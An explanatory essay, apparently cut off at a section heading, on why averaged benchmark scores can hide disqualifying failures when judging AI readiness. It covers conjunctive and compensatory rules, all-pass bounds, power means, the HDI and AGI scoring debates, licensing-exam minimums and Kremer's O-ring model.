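# Averaged scores and weakest-link failures in judging whether AI is ready

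## What it means to average a score, and when one failure disqualifies

People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems compare them mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark's main result is nearly always an average, such as the share of questions a system answered correctly or the share of grading criteria its work met. Averages are useful for ranking systems, but they are a less reliable guide to whether a system is ready for a particular job, because in many jobs an output is acceptable only if nothing essential in it is wrong.

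Suppose a road-building firm has an AI system write a bid for a council contract. The council's notice lists twenty requirements, including a price for each item of work, proof of insurance and a promise to hold the price for 90 days. The draft meets nineteen of them but holds the price for only 60 days, and the council's rules require the clerk to reject any bid that departs from the notice. A grader who gives one point per requirement would score the draft at 95%. If the firm sends it unchanged, the clerk will reject it, just as he would reject a bid that met only twelve.

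### Four levels of averaging

That 95% is an average over components, meaning the parts or requirements of a single output. Evaluators also average over test items, over repeated runs of the same item (most current systems give somewhat different answers each time), and over the users or situations in a deployment. A published score often combines several of these averages. *DistressBench* (2026), for example, tests how well language models support people in crisis. Each grading criterion is marked yes or no, and a response's score is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. A task's score is the mean of three attempts, and a model's score is the mean over 718 tasks. A result of 0.884 means that the model satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria on average. The same result could occur if most responses missed a little or if a few missed nearly everything.

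The road-building firm can run into the same difficulty. Suppose it has twenty regional offices, takes five notices from each, and runs four AI systems twenty times on every notice. Each system writes 2,000 bids and meets 95% of all the requirements. System A promises the 60-day price in every bid and gets everything else right. The other three write perfect bids except when they return an empty file. System B returns one on every run for five notices, each from a different office. System C returns one on one run in twenty for every notice, and System D returns one on every run for all five notices from one office.

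| System | Requirements met | Bids meeting all twenty | Notices with an acceptable bid on every run | Acceptable bids at the worst-served office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| D | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

The first column of figures is the mean score, the average share of components or items passed. The second is the all-pass rate, the share of outputs in which every required component passed. The all-pass rate reveals System A's failures but does not distinguish the other three systems. System B best fits what a reader would guess from "95%", because it cannot handle five notices and the firm can write those bids by hand. System C would suit someone who can check the file and rerun the system, but it would be a poor choice for an unattended process that has to work every time. Evaluators measure that kind of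 reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. System D works perfectly for nineteen offices but fails completely for another.

Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in real evaluations too. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives figures from a study in which evaluators added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven. The pairs share questions and related models, so the results show that this cancelling can happen but not how often.

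### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns many separate results into one score or verdict. The psychology of judgement supplies names for the two main families. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. The ordinary example is the weighted average,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the score on one component and each w its weight. A poor x₁ lowers S by a fixed amount, and a good enough x₂ restores it. A conjunctive rule instead sets a minimum for every component, and the whole passes only if each x reaches its own minimum. Nothing can buy back a shortfall.

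*Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) quotes the psychologist Clyde Coombs's 1951 description of the second pattern, in which "several attributes are required, each to a minimum degree". Coombs paired it with a disjunctive pattern, in which one satisfactory attribute is enough. Jedidi and Kohli treat both as versions of a single rule, that an option must satisfy at least t of m criteria. Setting t = 1 gives the disjunctive rule, and t = m gives the conjunctive one. The council applies t = 20 to the bid. A grader who sets the pass mark at 18 out of 20 applies a laxer rule, under which any two requirements can be missing.

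Selection for jobs offers a familiar case. In Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, the example is an applicant for work as a pilot, whose poor eyesight no amount of intelligence can offset. Ogilvie was testing ideas of the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, who in 1970 had put the conjunctive rule into a form that researchers could fit to people's actual decisions. Einhorn's approximation adds up the logarithms of the attributes instead of the attributes themselves:

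log Y = b₁ log X₁ + b₂ log X₂ + … + bₙ log Xₙ.

This amounts to raising each attribute to a power and multiplying the results. If one attribute is close to zero, it pulls the product down, however high the others are.

The evidence that people judge in this way is mixed. Einhorn found that the conjunctive and disjunctive forms fitted certain decisions better than a weighted sum did. In a later study by Einhorn, which Ogilvie reviews, the conjunctive form fitted better than the weighted sum when students chose between jobs, but only equally well when staff and students judged applicants to graduate school. Most other researchers found that the weighted sum fitted best. Ogilvie asked people to rate 40 job applicants on six scores, and the weighted sum again fitted better overall. The conjunctive form matched it in one experiment when the instructions stressed the consequences of a bad decision,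 but that result did not recur in a second experiment.

However, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that a weighted sum closely approximates a wide range of rules, provided that more of an attribute never counts against an option. Judgements may therefore fit a weighted sum well even if the judges would never forgive one particular defect. How people judge also doesn't settle which rule a job calls for. Einhorn's work, as Ogilvie reads it, favours the conjunctive rule when accepting something that should have failed would have serious consequences.

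It also matters how the parts contribute to the value of the whole. In a weakest-link case, the worst essential part sets that value. Good spark plugs don't help a car if its transmission is broken, for example. In a strong-link case, such as recorded music, the best item sets the value and people can ignore the bad ones. Both examples come from the newsletter Experimental History, where a reader's comment reasonably adds that some problems fit neither case and are better addressed by raising the general level of quality. Economists study a version of the weakest-link case called O-ring production.

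One AI system can face all of these in a morning. The road-building firm needs only one good slogan out of the fifty it asks for, but one bad clause in a bid is enough to lose the contract.

Scoring a weakest-link case by a compensatory rule can hide a critical failure. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of software that reads invoices and bank statements. The usual measure is the share of characters or words that the software gets wrong, so a wrong letter in a paragraph counts about as much as a shifted decimal point that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can rank a system higher even though it is worse on a critical dimension. This happens when the system's weighted gains elsewhere exceed its weighted loss on the critical dimension. Giving that dimension a heavier weight makes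 the reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lonkar instead proposes separate gates for errors in amounts, signs, identifiers and the like, which a system must pass whatever its total score.

Such a requirement is a veto criterion, meaning that an output that fails it is rejected regardless of its other scores. Vetoes let an evaluator use an average for most purposes and apply a conjunctive rule only where it is needed. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades the maturity of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) this way. An agent's score sets a provisional level, and gates then cap the level it can reach. Varying the scoring changed the provisional level for a median of 9 out of 30 agents, but it changed the final level for at most one, because the gates were limiting the agents' levels. When vetoes constrain the results this much, the choice of gates affects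 them far more than the choice of weights.

### Readiness depends on the purpose and the checking

Readiness here means fitness for a stated purpose with a stated amount of human checking. The faulty bid shows why the definition needs both parts. An employee who compares every draft with the notice before it goes out can correct the 60-day clause in a minute. The same system, with the same mean score, loses the bidder the contract if its drafts go out unread.

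*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) makes a similar distinction between capability, which is what an agent can do under test, and readiness, which belongs to the whole arrangement in which the agent works, including legal duties and supervision. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), takes a comparable position. It ties trust in a model to a "context of use", meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a given question, and calls for evidence and oversight that match the risk. According to a summary by the DiMe Society, this risk depends on how much the model's output counts beside other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

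Two systems with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The researchers then looked for the cheapest way to reach 76% reliability by sending some verdicts to a human. People had to review 39.2% of the cases with GPT-5.4, but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. The cost of checking depends heavily on whether anyone can tell in advance which answers are likely to be wrong, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

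A single product can also be ready for one purpose and not for another. Reynolds gives the invented example of an Ontario law firm that uses one AI application to draft memos on two questions of employment law, with lawyers reviewing every memo. The firm wants to be confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos still contain a substantive defect, and it treats any untraceable citation as disqualifying. On termination clauses, 38 of 200 drafts are defective, and one is still defective after review. On periods of notice, 52 of 200 are defective, and 18 are still defective after review, with two untraceable citations among the final memos. The application is ready for the first question but not the second, though the software and review procedure are the same for both. The numbers are made up, but the structure is realistic, and an average over all 400 memos would hide the difference between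 the two questions.

### The inference from a high average to readiness

A company that cites a high benchmark score as a reason to deploy a system is relying on more than the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the general formula that a measurement together with a set of assumptions yields an inference, while the measurement alone yields very little. Inferring readiness from a high average depends on four premises.

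1. The score measures what users need.
2. The test items resemble the use.
3. Losses from failures add up, and successes can offset them.
4. Rare severe failures are already bounded, whether by the nature of the task or by some safeguard.

The conclusion is that a high average means the system is ready.

The first two premises correspond to conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for any benchmark. Its scoring must reflect real performance of the task, and its results must carry over to cases outside the test. For a decision to use a system, they add that the decision rule must reflect utility, meaning what the outcomes are worth. The third and fourth premises state what this requires when the score is an average.

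If all four premises hold, the inference is sound. Let v be the value of one output to its user, negative if the output does harm. By the third premise, N uses are worth v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N, which is N times the average of v. The first premise allows the score to stand in for v, and the second allows the average over test items to stand in for the average in use. The fourth rules out a loss so rare that the test never sampled it and so large that it would outweigh the rest of the sum. A high enough average then means that the deployment is worth having, where "high enough" depends on the purpose and on the time and money that any checking takes.

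Plenty of ordinary work comes close to this. Suppose the road-building firm uses an AI system only to sort incoming notices by type of work. Next month's notices will look like last month's, each misfiled notice takes a clerk about two minutes to correct, and nothing worse can happen because the clerk sees every notice. At 95% accuracy, the firm loses about ten minutes per hundred notices, so the manager can decide almost entirely from the average.

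Strength in one of the four premises does not make up for weakness in another. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the conclusion may fall even if the others are intact. For example, excellent evidence that the test items resemble the use does not bound a rare disaster. The case for trusting an average therefore requires every premise to hold, as does a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

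## What a mean hides, and the rules between mean and minimum

The third premise of that argument, that losses add up and successes can offset them, fails for the council bid because the firm loses the contract if it misses a single requirement. A mean score still gives some information about how many bids will be acceptable, and a short calculation gives the limits.

### The range that a mean leaves open

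Suppose an evaluator tests N outputs, each with m required components, and finds that a share q of all the components passed. There are Nm components altogether, so Nm(1 − q) of them failed. Let F be the number of outputs that contain at least one failure. Since each of these outputs uses up at least one of the failures, there cannot be more such outputs than failures:

F ≤ Nm(1 − q).

Each of them also contains at most m failures, so together they hold at most Fm. All the failures have to fit, which means that Nm(1 − q) ≤ Fm, or

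F ≥ N(1 − q).

The all-pass rate is 1 − F/N. Dividing both inequalities by N and subtracting from 1 gives

max(0, 1 − m(1 − q)) ≤ all-pass rate ≤ q,

where the "max" is there because a rate cannot be negative.

For the road-building firm, m = 20 and q = 0.95. Bids therefore average one failure each (20 × 0.05 = 1), and the all-pass rate can be anything from 0% to 95%. System A had one failure in every bid, so its all-pass rate was 0%. System B's failures were all concentrated in one bid out of every twenty, with all twenty components failing, so its all-pass rate was 95%. The calculation assumes nothing about why components fail, so it holds for any system and any test.

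| Required components | Mean score | Lowest possible all-pass rate | If failures are independent and equally likely | Highest possible all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 50 | 95% | 0% | 8% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |

The mean is informative when the average output has far less than one failure. A firm needs a mean score of at least 99.5% to be sure that at least 90% of its twenty-part bids are flawless, however the failures are distributed. At a mean of 95%, the average bid has one failure, and the share of flawless bids could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

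Unequal weights can widen the gap between the mean score and the all-pass rate. If the requirement with the least weight carries a share w of the total, a bid can fail while losing only w from its score. For a mean score of q, the lower limit on the all-pass rate is then 1 − (1 − q)/w. If a required component carries 1% of the weight, the mean score can be 99% even when no bid meets every requirement.

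Evaluators can narrow the range by publishing the pass rate of each component. The all-pass rate cannot exceed the lowest of these, so System A's 0% on the 90-day price means its all-pass rate is also 0%. But System B passes each component 95% of the time, and so would a system that failed one requirement in every bid, a different one each time. To tell these two systems apart, evaluators have to count the bids with no failures, which takes almost no extra work because they already have the component results.

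### Independence and clustering

A common way to estimate the chance that every component passes is to multiply their pass probabilities. If each of twenty components passes with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all of them pass with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Applying this to a published mean assumes that every component's pass probability equals the mean and that the components pass independently. Errors in these two assumptions can bias the estimate in different directions.

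One assumption is that all twenty requirements are equally hard. Suppose instead that ten never fail and the other ten each pass 90% of the time. The mean is still 95%, but the all-pass rate under independence drops slightly, from 36% to 35% (0.9¹⁰). If nineteen never fail and one always does, it drops to zero. For a given mean, unequal pass rates can only lower the product, so 36% is the highest all-pass rate possible under independence.

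The other assumption is independence, which fails when outputs differ in difficulty. Suppose half the council notices are so clear that the system meets every requirement, while on the other half it meets each requirement 90% of the time. The mean is again 95%. The system writes a flawless bid for every clear notice and for about 12% of the unclear ones, so the all-pass rate is 56%. Because the failures cluster in the bids for unclear notices, more bids have no failures than independence would predict.

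An exact formula covers all these cases. Let c be the average number of failed components in an output that has any. The total number of failures is then Fc, so

all-pass rate = 1 − m(1 − q)/c.

For the firm, the all-pass rate is 1 − 1/c, where c is the average number of failures in a spoiled bid. Anyone who knows the mean therefore needs only c to calculate the all-pass rate. The rate is 0% if spoiled bids contain one failure each, 50% if they average two, 80% if they average five and 95% if every requirement in them fails. If failures were independent, c would be about 1.56.

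Failures often cluster because they share a traceable source. A system that opens last year's price list will get every price in the bid wrong, and one that misreads the notice may miss half its requirements. These are common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate parts. At a fixed mean score they raise the all-pass rate, because the extra failures fall in bids that would have been lost anyway. The worst pattern for the firm is one small, unrelated error in every long document. The clerk then rejects every bid, even though the mean score is excellent and a reader finds little wrong on any page.

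### Power means

So far each component has either passed or failed. When components have graded scores, evaluators can choose from rules that range from the ordinary average to the minimum. For example, two systems might be scored from 0 to 100 on five abilities, where Profile A is (95, 95, 95, 95, 20) and Profile B is 78 on all five.

| Rule | Exponent p | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
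| Maximum | +∞ | 95 | 78 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 80 | 78 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 | 78 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 54 | 78 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 20 | 78 |

Profile A ranks ahead under the arithmetic mean but behind under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. The ranking reverses at an exponent of about three-quarters, which is only a mild departure from ordinary averaging.

All five rules are cases of the power mean. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), which concerns measures of national wellbeing, gives the general form:

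M_p = [(w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)]^(1/p).

Each x is a score and each w a weight. At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which for n equally weighted scores is the nth root of their product. Lower exponents give more influence to the low scores, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Exponents above 1 give more influence to the high scores, which would suit a strong-link case.

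The exponent determines how much a gain on one component counts relative to the same gain on another. With equal weights, a small gain on a component that scores x raises the mean (y/x)^(1−p) times as much as the same gain on a component that scores y. For Profile A, an extra point on the ability at 20 counts the same as an extra point on one at 95 under the arithmetic mean, 4.75 times as much under the geometric mean, and about 23 times as much under the harmonic mean.

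*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that produce long videos, uses the geometric mean for this reason. It scores each video on whether it follows the specification, stays consistent and looks plausible. A video that scores 0.6 on all three ties with one that scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05 under ordinary averaging, but the geometric mean leaves the first at 0.6 and cuts the second to about 0.33. The minimum would also give the implausible video a low score, but *VAHBench* rejects that rule because it ignores every improvement outside the worst dimension. A developer who doubled a system's consistency might see no change in the score.

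A power mean still can't replace a set of minimum standards. Suppose a job requires at least 50 on every ability. A system with scores of (95, 95, 95, 95, 45) fails that requirement, yet its geometric mean is 82, higher than Profile B's 78. The formula penalises unevenness whether or not the low score is below what the job needs. An evaluator who knows the minimums can apply them directly, using veto criteria if only some abilities are essential.

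Sometimes the choice of rule hardly affects the ranking. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ranked language models by the energy they used across seven benchmark components, once by the total and once by the geometric mean. The rank correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.985, where 1 would mean identical orders. Such close agreement is expected when models that use little energy on one benchmark tend to use little on the rest. If one system's scores are all the same multiple of another's, every power mean ranks the pair in the same order.

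Calculating the score under two rules and comparing the results is therefore useful and takes little work. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how economically organisations use AI models, recommends treating a disagreement between the arithmetic and geometric means as a finding in its own right. An organisation that ranks well only on the arithmetic mean does so because its strong metrics offset a weak one.

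### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its mean

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made this switch in 2010, and economists argued about it for years. Its Human Development Index (HDI) compares countries by life expectancy, schooling and income, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two versions, which with L, S and Y for the three scores are

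old HDI = (L + S + Y)/3,

new HDI = (L × S × Y)^(1/3).

According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, UNDP wanted to stop treating the index's three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Under the old formula, a country could offset any loss of life expectancy with a large enough rise in its income score.

One complaint about the switch to a geometric mean was that some countries lost more than others. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same scores, and the gap grows as the scores become more uneven. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from NYU DRI, a development research institute at New York University, a critic kept the 2010 data fixed and changed only the formula. Scores fell considerably for countries with a low HDI, a disproportionate number of which were in sub-Saharan Africa. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us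 about Africa* includes a reply to the charge that the index is biased against Africa by design.

A deeper problem, which the economist Martin Ravallion points out in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, is that the new formula greatly reduced the weight the index implicitly gives to longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. Suppose a poor country scores 0.5 on life expectancy, 0.3 on schooling and 0.2 on income, while a rich country scores 0.9 on all three. Under the old formula, a gain of 0.01 in the life expectancy score added 0.0033 to either country's index. Under the new one, it still adds 0.0033 in the rich country but only 0.0021 in the poor one. The same gain in the poor country's income score adds 0.0051, because a geometric mean increases most when the lowest score rises.

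UNDP adopted a formula meant to keep higher income from fully offsetting lower life expectancy, but the change also reduced the credit a poor country gets for raising life expectancy. Anand calls Ravallion's criticism compelling.

Defenders of the new HDI looked at how it ranked countries. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compared it with alternatives that Ravallion had proposed and found that they mostly ranked countries alike. Where the rankings differed, the HDI's arguably fit the index's purpose better. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly, even though the alternatives have more sensible trade-offs.

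The two tests can give different results because a ranking depends on how a formula orders whole profiles, while a trade-off depends on how much the score rises when one ability improves slightly. Trade-offs matter for AI benchmarks whenever developers work to raise the score. A geometric mean rises most when they improve the weakest ability, whether or not any user needs that ability.

### The dispute over averaged AGI scores

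A similar argument began in 2025 over how to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following a theory that psychologists built from more than a century of ability testing, and weights them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

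Behind GPT-5's 57% is a very uneven profile. As percentages of the maximum in each domain, its scores were:

| Domain | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% |
| General knowledge | 90% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 70% |
| Hearing | 60% |
| Working memory | 40% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% |
| Vision | 40% |
| Speed | 30% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% |

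Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall and 0% on storing memories, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit its use. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and they advise evaluators to publish the score for each domain along with the total. They reserve the name AGI for a total of 100%, which a mean can reach only if every domain scores 100%. How the domain scores are combined therefore affects only how close to AGI a system appears to be when it falls short.

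Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the mean makes current systems look much closer to AGI than they are. Reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting storage, so in Fourati's view excellence in mathematics cannot make up for having no memory. Fourati proposes averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1, which avoids having to defend any single exponent.

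| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Averaged over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(GPT-5's arithmetic mean is one point higher here than in the original table, which is what a working-memory score of 50% in place of 40% would produce. The difference barely affects the other figures.)

The fall from 58% to 24% looks like a discovery about GPT-5. Much of it, however, comes from a technical constant. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others are, and the harmonic mean requires dividing by zero. Fourati therefore raises any score below a small floor, ε, up to that floor. GPT-5's score for storing memories was zero, so ε takes its place in the calculation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other nine scores multiply to about 0.00907, and the geometric mean is

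(0.00907 × ε)^(1/10).

With Fourati's ε of 0.000001, this is about 16%. It rises to about 39% if ε is 0.01 and falls to about 8% if ε is 0.000000001, the floor in *The Token Efficiency Index*. With a floor of 0.01, the score averaged over all exponents also rises, from 24% to about 36%, but the arithmetic mean rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The theory doesn't determine which floor is right. Fourati describes ε as "a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor", and on that reading 0.01 is easier to defend than one in a million. If a system gets none of 100 test questions right, its true success rate could still be almost 3%. No practical test of memory could distinguish a success rate of one in a million from one in a thousand, but raising one of ten scores from the lower figure to the higher about doubles their geometric mean.

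The floor also distorts the value of progress. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% rather than 0% for storing memories, and takes the large rise in its overall score as a sign that modest improvements to the weakest abilities bring disproportionate gains. With the original floor, the geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%, but about 24 points of that rise come from raising the memory score from 0% to 1%, and only about 16 come from raising it from 1% to 30%. It is hard to believe that the first improvement is worth more than the second.

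Dividing the tests more finely causes a similar problem. When Fourati applies an unweighted geometric mean inside the reasoning domain, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to about 5%, because it scored zero on adapting to unstated rules, one of five subskills. An evaluator who had tested reasoning as a single skill would have seen no such drop. An arithmetic mean with fixed weights gives the same total however one groups the tests.

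Fourati also cites results on other tests as support for the new score. GPT-5's 24% is much closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the roughly 6% it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

This is weak evidence. It rests on two models and two benchmarks, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard's headline figure is itself a harmonic mean, which will tend to resemble any other formula that gives low scores extra weight. More fundamentally, a system's score on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the questions. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3,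 the next benchmark in the series. A general score that matched one of these results would be far from the other. Better evidence would show, over many systems, that the new score predicts success at some practical task where the plain mean does not.

The objection to the plain mean still holds. GPT-5 scored zero on an ability that many jobs need, and readers can't tell that from the mean of 57%. But publishing all ten scores shows the gap without anyone having to choose a constant.

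### Newer profiles and the return of the minimum

Newer models have long since overtaken the ones these scores describe. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it gives no total for a current model. Newer models are still uneven, however. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a group of systems, and two of Google's Gemini 3 models came out highest overall. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, and planning, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. Some systems scored higher than others, but their profiles had much the same shape, so changing the rule for combining abilities would alter every system's score while leaving their order largely as it was.

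By November 2026 the gaps were harder to tabulate. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI and called its remaining unevenness "jagged". The model rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. Mollick and other AI systems checked the result and found no major errors. But the first version was, in Mollick's words, "accurate and joyless", and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not detected the problems by itself.

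A grader checking a list of facts would have given that first version a very high mean score. The missing component was whether anyone would want to take the course, and no aggregation rule can account for a component that nobody scored. One user's experiments can't show how common such gaps are, but they show a kind of weakness that the 2025 profiles were not built to detect.

Mollick also uses a different definition of AGI, as AI that is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. Under this definition, a system could fail at a large minority of tasks and still qualify, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in every domain. Two people can therefore agree on exactly what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, because they combine the same facts by different rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*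 (2026) makes a related objection to the ten-domain definition, that the theory fixes the domains but leaves the weights and the aggregation rule to the evaluator.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties without combining the results into an overall score. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report where the system falls among them on each faculty. Their milestones require a system to do well enough on every faculty, for example by scoring above the human median on all ten. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They add that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the work it is meant for.

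Many capable adults would miss even the lower milestone, which requires scoring above the median on all ten faculties. By definition, half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. With m = 10 and q = 0.5, the earlier bound puts the share above the median on all ten between 0% and 50%. The share would be about 0.1% if the faculties were independent, but the true share is larger because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. It would reach 50% only if the same half of the sample scored above the median on every faculty.

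### Minimum marks in licensing exams

Professional bodies have long had to decide whether a candidate's strengths may offset a weakness. Accountants in the United States must score at least 75 on each of the four sections of the Uniform CPA Examination. The Uniform Bar Examination for lawyers combines its sections into one total, so good multiple-choice answers can make up for poor essays. Supporters of section minimums argue that they protect the public, because a client with a tax problem gains little from an accountant who is good at auditing but weak on tax.

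The main argument against separate minimums is that exams measure imperfectly, so each extra minimum makes a competent candidate more likely to fail through bad luck. The effect can be large. Suppose an exam has four equal sections, and luck (which questions come up, how well the candidate slept) independently shifts each section score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one unit. A competent candidate's true level is one unit above the pass mark in every section. A deficient candidate's true level is one unit above it in three sections and one unit below it in the fourth.

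| Rule | Competent candidate fails | Deficient candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Total score only | 2% | 84% |
| Minimum in every section | 50% | 9% |
| Minimum in every section, one retake of each failed section | 10% | 27% |
| Minimum in every section, sections four times as long | 9% | 2% |

These figures are calculated for two imaginary candidates, so they show how large the effect can be, not how often real boards make the wrong decision. Under a total score, good and bad luck in different sections partly cancel, so the competent candidate almost always passes. The deficient candidate usually passes too, because three good sections outweigh the bad one. Section minimums catch the deficient candidate, but they also fail about half of the candidates who are as good as the competent one, because each has an 84% chance of passing any one section and therefore only about a 50% chance (0.84⁴)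 of passing all four.

With retakes, most of the competent candidates pass, but the deficient candidate also gets a second chance to get lucky. Making the sections longer reduces both errors, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the effect of luck. The section scores also may not be independent. If a bad night's sleep lowered all four by the same amount, the clustering effect would this time work in the candidate's favour, and section minimums would fail only 16% of competent candidates.

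The same arithmetic applies to any grader that judges AI outputs by an all-or-nothing rule. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of sound components, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 18% of flawless twenty-part bids.

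## O-ring production and creative work

A licensing board can choose how to combine a candidate's marks, but in some kinds of production nobody has that choice, because the product loses its value when one task goes wrong. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although almost everything else on board was working.

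### Kremer's model

Kremer gives each task a quality q between 0 and 1, meaning the share of the product's full value that survives the way a worker does that task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might take 5% off the value every time, or might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. Expected output is then

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × Y_max,

where Y_max is what the firm would produce if every task went perfectly. Unlike the geometric mean, this formula takes no nth root, so every imperfect task takes something off the total. Ten tasks at 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9, but output is only 35% of the maximum.

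Suppose a studio makes a short cartoon in ten tasks. It does nine of them fairly well, including the script, the drawing and the editing, but the sound is terrible.

| Quality of the ten tasks | Average quality | Output as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.9, sound at 0.1 | 0.82 | 4% |
| Nine at 1, sound at 0.1 | 0.91 | 10% |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 35% |
| All ten at 0.99 | 0.99 | 90% |

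If the studio perfects the nine good tasks, output rises from 4% to 10%. If it instead brings the sound up to the standard of the rest, output rises to 35%. The average quality is almost the same under both plans, but slightly higher under the first, which produces less.

The nine improvements together multiply output by about 2.6, but they add little in absolute terms because the sound, at 0.1, cuts output to a tenth of what the other tasks achieve. Better sound is likewise worth more when the other tasks are good. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 80 percentage points of output if the other nine tasks are perfect, 31 if each is at 0.9, and less than a fifth of a point if each is at 0.5.

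Kremer used this property to explain why skilled people tend to work together. Suppose a product needs two workers, and four are available, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Pairing workers with the same q yields 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products, while two mixed pairs yield 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

These results depend on Kremer's assumption that quantity can't replace quality within a task. For example, a restaurant can't replace one excellent chef with three mediocre ones. The assumption usually holds for people, but less clearly for software that can produce fifty versions of something in an afternoon.

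### Automating some of the tasks

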